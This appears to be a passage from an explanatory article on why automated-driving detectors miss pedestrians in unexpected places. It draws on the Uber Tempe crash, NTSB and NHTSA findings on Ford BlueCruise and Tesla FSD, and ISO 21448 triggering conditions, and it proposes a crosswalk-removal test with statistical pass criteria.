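Radar has a different weakness. Bridges, signs and guard rails all return strong signals, so many driver-assistance systems give little weight to stationary radar returns at high speed. This also relies on an assumption about place, that a stationary object on a fast road is probably harmless. The assumption is wrong for a broken-down car or someone standing beside it.

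Tracking is most useful against brief, random misses. It also helps when a person's surroundings change, for example when a tracker that has followed a pedestrian along the sidewalk keeps tracking her as she steps into the road. It helps much less when her surroundings have been unusual since she came into view, because no track ever starts.

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system, which used a camera and radar, was inactive while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk and estimated that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it shows what a different braking design could have done with a correct detection, but not whether the camera would have recognised a woman with a bicycle on a dark road.

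### Official findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent US investigations have found failures to detect road users in unexpected places, but none has shown that the place itself was the cause. The closest cases involve BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system for highways. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in 2024 in which Mustang Mach-Es drove into stationary vehicles at highway speed.

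In the San Antonio crash, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate at night. The NTSB found that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact. According to the trade article *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, BlueCruise did not detect the Honda and the automatic emergency braking did not respond.

There are simpler explanations for the crash than the unusual sight of a stopped car in a motorway lane. WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026) reports that another driver told investigators the Honda's tail lights and hazard lights were off. NTSB also says a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes at the last moment to avoid the Honda. The Chevrolet may have blocked the Ford's sensors until then. Isolating the effect of the motorway lane would require a comparison with an equally dark car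 that came into view equally late in an ordinary place.

The Philadelphia crash killed two men who were on foot on Interstate 95 after getting out of their cars. The findings, however, concern the stationary vehicles, one of which the Ford hit first. In January 2025, NHTSA had already reported that BlueCruise's cruise control, which combines camera and radar, had limitations in detecting stationary vehicles in certain conditions. NHTSA describes this cruise control as designed to detect cars, trucks, motorcycles and bicycles, and does not mention pedestrians. As in Tempe, a person on the road may fall outside the specification of one function, and safety then depends on another, here the separate Pre-Collision Assist.

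NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine incidents in which the system did not detect in time that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. One of the incidents killed a pedestrian. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), adds that the pedestrian was a 71-year-old woman who had left her car on an Arizona motorway in 2023 to help direct traffic after an earlier crash in sun glare.

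The pedestrian was somewhere drivers expect only vehicles, which is the kind of case that worries researchers in this area. However, NHTSA's analysis is about visibility, and glare could have hidden her on any road. Both the glare and the unusual location may have contributed, because the surrounding scene is most useful to a detector when the image of the person is poor.

### Turning an unusual place into a test

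ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases, where a hazard arises although nothing in the vehicle is broken, for instance because the software misperceives the surroundings. ISO considers these hazards especially relevant to machine learning.

ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads to the mistake. The weakness it exposes may be an insufficiency of specification, where the requirements leave something out, as Uber's did with jaywalking pedestrians. It may also be a performance insufficiency, where the technology falls short, as it would in a detector that fails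 to detect people on bare asphalt.

ISO 21448 uses the term "potential triggering condition" until someone demonstrates the effect. A person on the carriageway where there is no crosswalk is one of many such conditions. Wan (2025) notes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, that no mature method exists for identifying them systematically. Crash statistics are a sensible place to start looking for them.

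A test needs video sequences of pedestrians crossing on a marked crosswalk as the car approaches, in three versions:

| Version | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pedestrian on the crosswalk, unedited | Performance in an ordinary place |
| Test | Same sequence with the stripes erased | Effect of the missing crosswalk |
| Control | Stripes intact, equal area of empty asphalt erased and refilled | Effect of the editing |

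On a test track, engineers could avoid the editing by laying down a temporary crosswalk and then removing it. A second run with the crosswalk in place would serve as the control, to measure how much results vary between runs. Either way, most of the sequences should be at night, when most pedestrian deaths happen.

The developer has to set the pass criterion before the test, and it needs two parts, one of which concerns safety. At 50 km/h, with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so the developer could require a stable detection by 30 metres. If the detector does this in all 299 independent test sequences, the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of such approaches. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 sequences without a failure.

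Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often cars meet people on the carriageway. ISO's acceptance criterion, the level of risk that counts as reasonable, can be expressed as one accident per a given number of kilometres. If a car met a pedestrian on the carriageway every 1,000 km, a 1% failure rate would mean one late detection every 100,000 km, before accounting for the other sensors or the driver.

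For the context part of the criterion, the developer could require that removing the crosswalk lower recall by at most 3 points, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Suppose the test has 1,000 pedestrians, each scored in one frame at the same distance. Without the crosswalk, the detector misses 30 pedestrians it had found and finds 15 it had missed. Recall falls by 1.5 points, with an interval reaching up to 2.8, so the detector passes. With 400 pedestrians, 12 lost and 6 gained, recall again falls by 1.5 points, but the interval reaches 3.6 and the detector fails. This is appropriate because using a smaller test should not make it easier to pass.

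Both parts are necessary. A detector that detects everyone too late, with or without a crosswalk, passes the context criterion but is still dangerous. One that detects people at 60 metres on a crosswalk and at 35 metres without it meets the safety requirement at 50 km/h, but the lost 25 metres would matter on a faster road. If a detector fails and the control shows no comparable loss, the missing crosswalk is an actual triggering condition for that detector, and the developer has to improve the detector or restrict where and how fast the car may drive itself.

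Passing the test at 50 km/h doesn't show that a detector would pass at motorway speed. At 100 km/h the same calculation gives a stopping distance of about 69 metres, where a person 1.7 metres tall is only 25 pixels high in the image. The developer would have to repeat the test at that distance, with people on the hard shoulder and in the lane.
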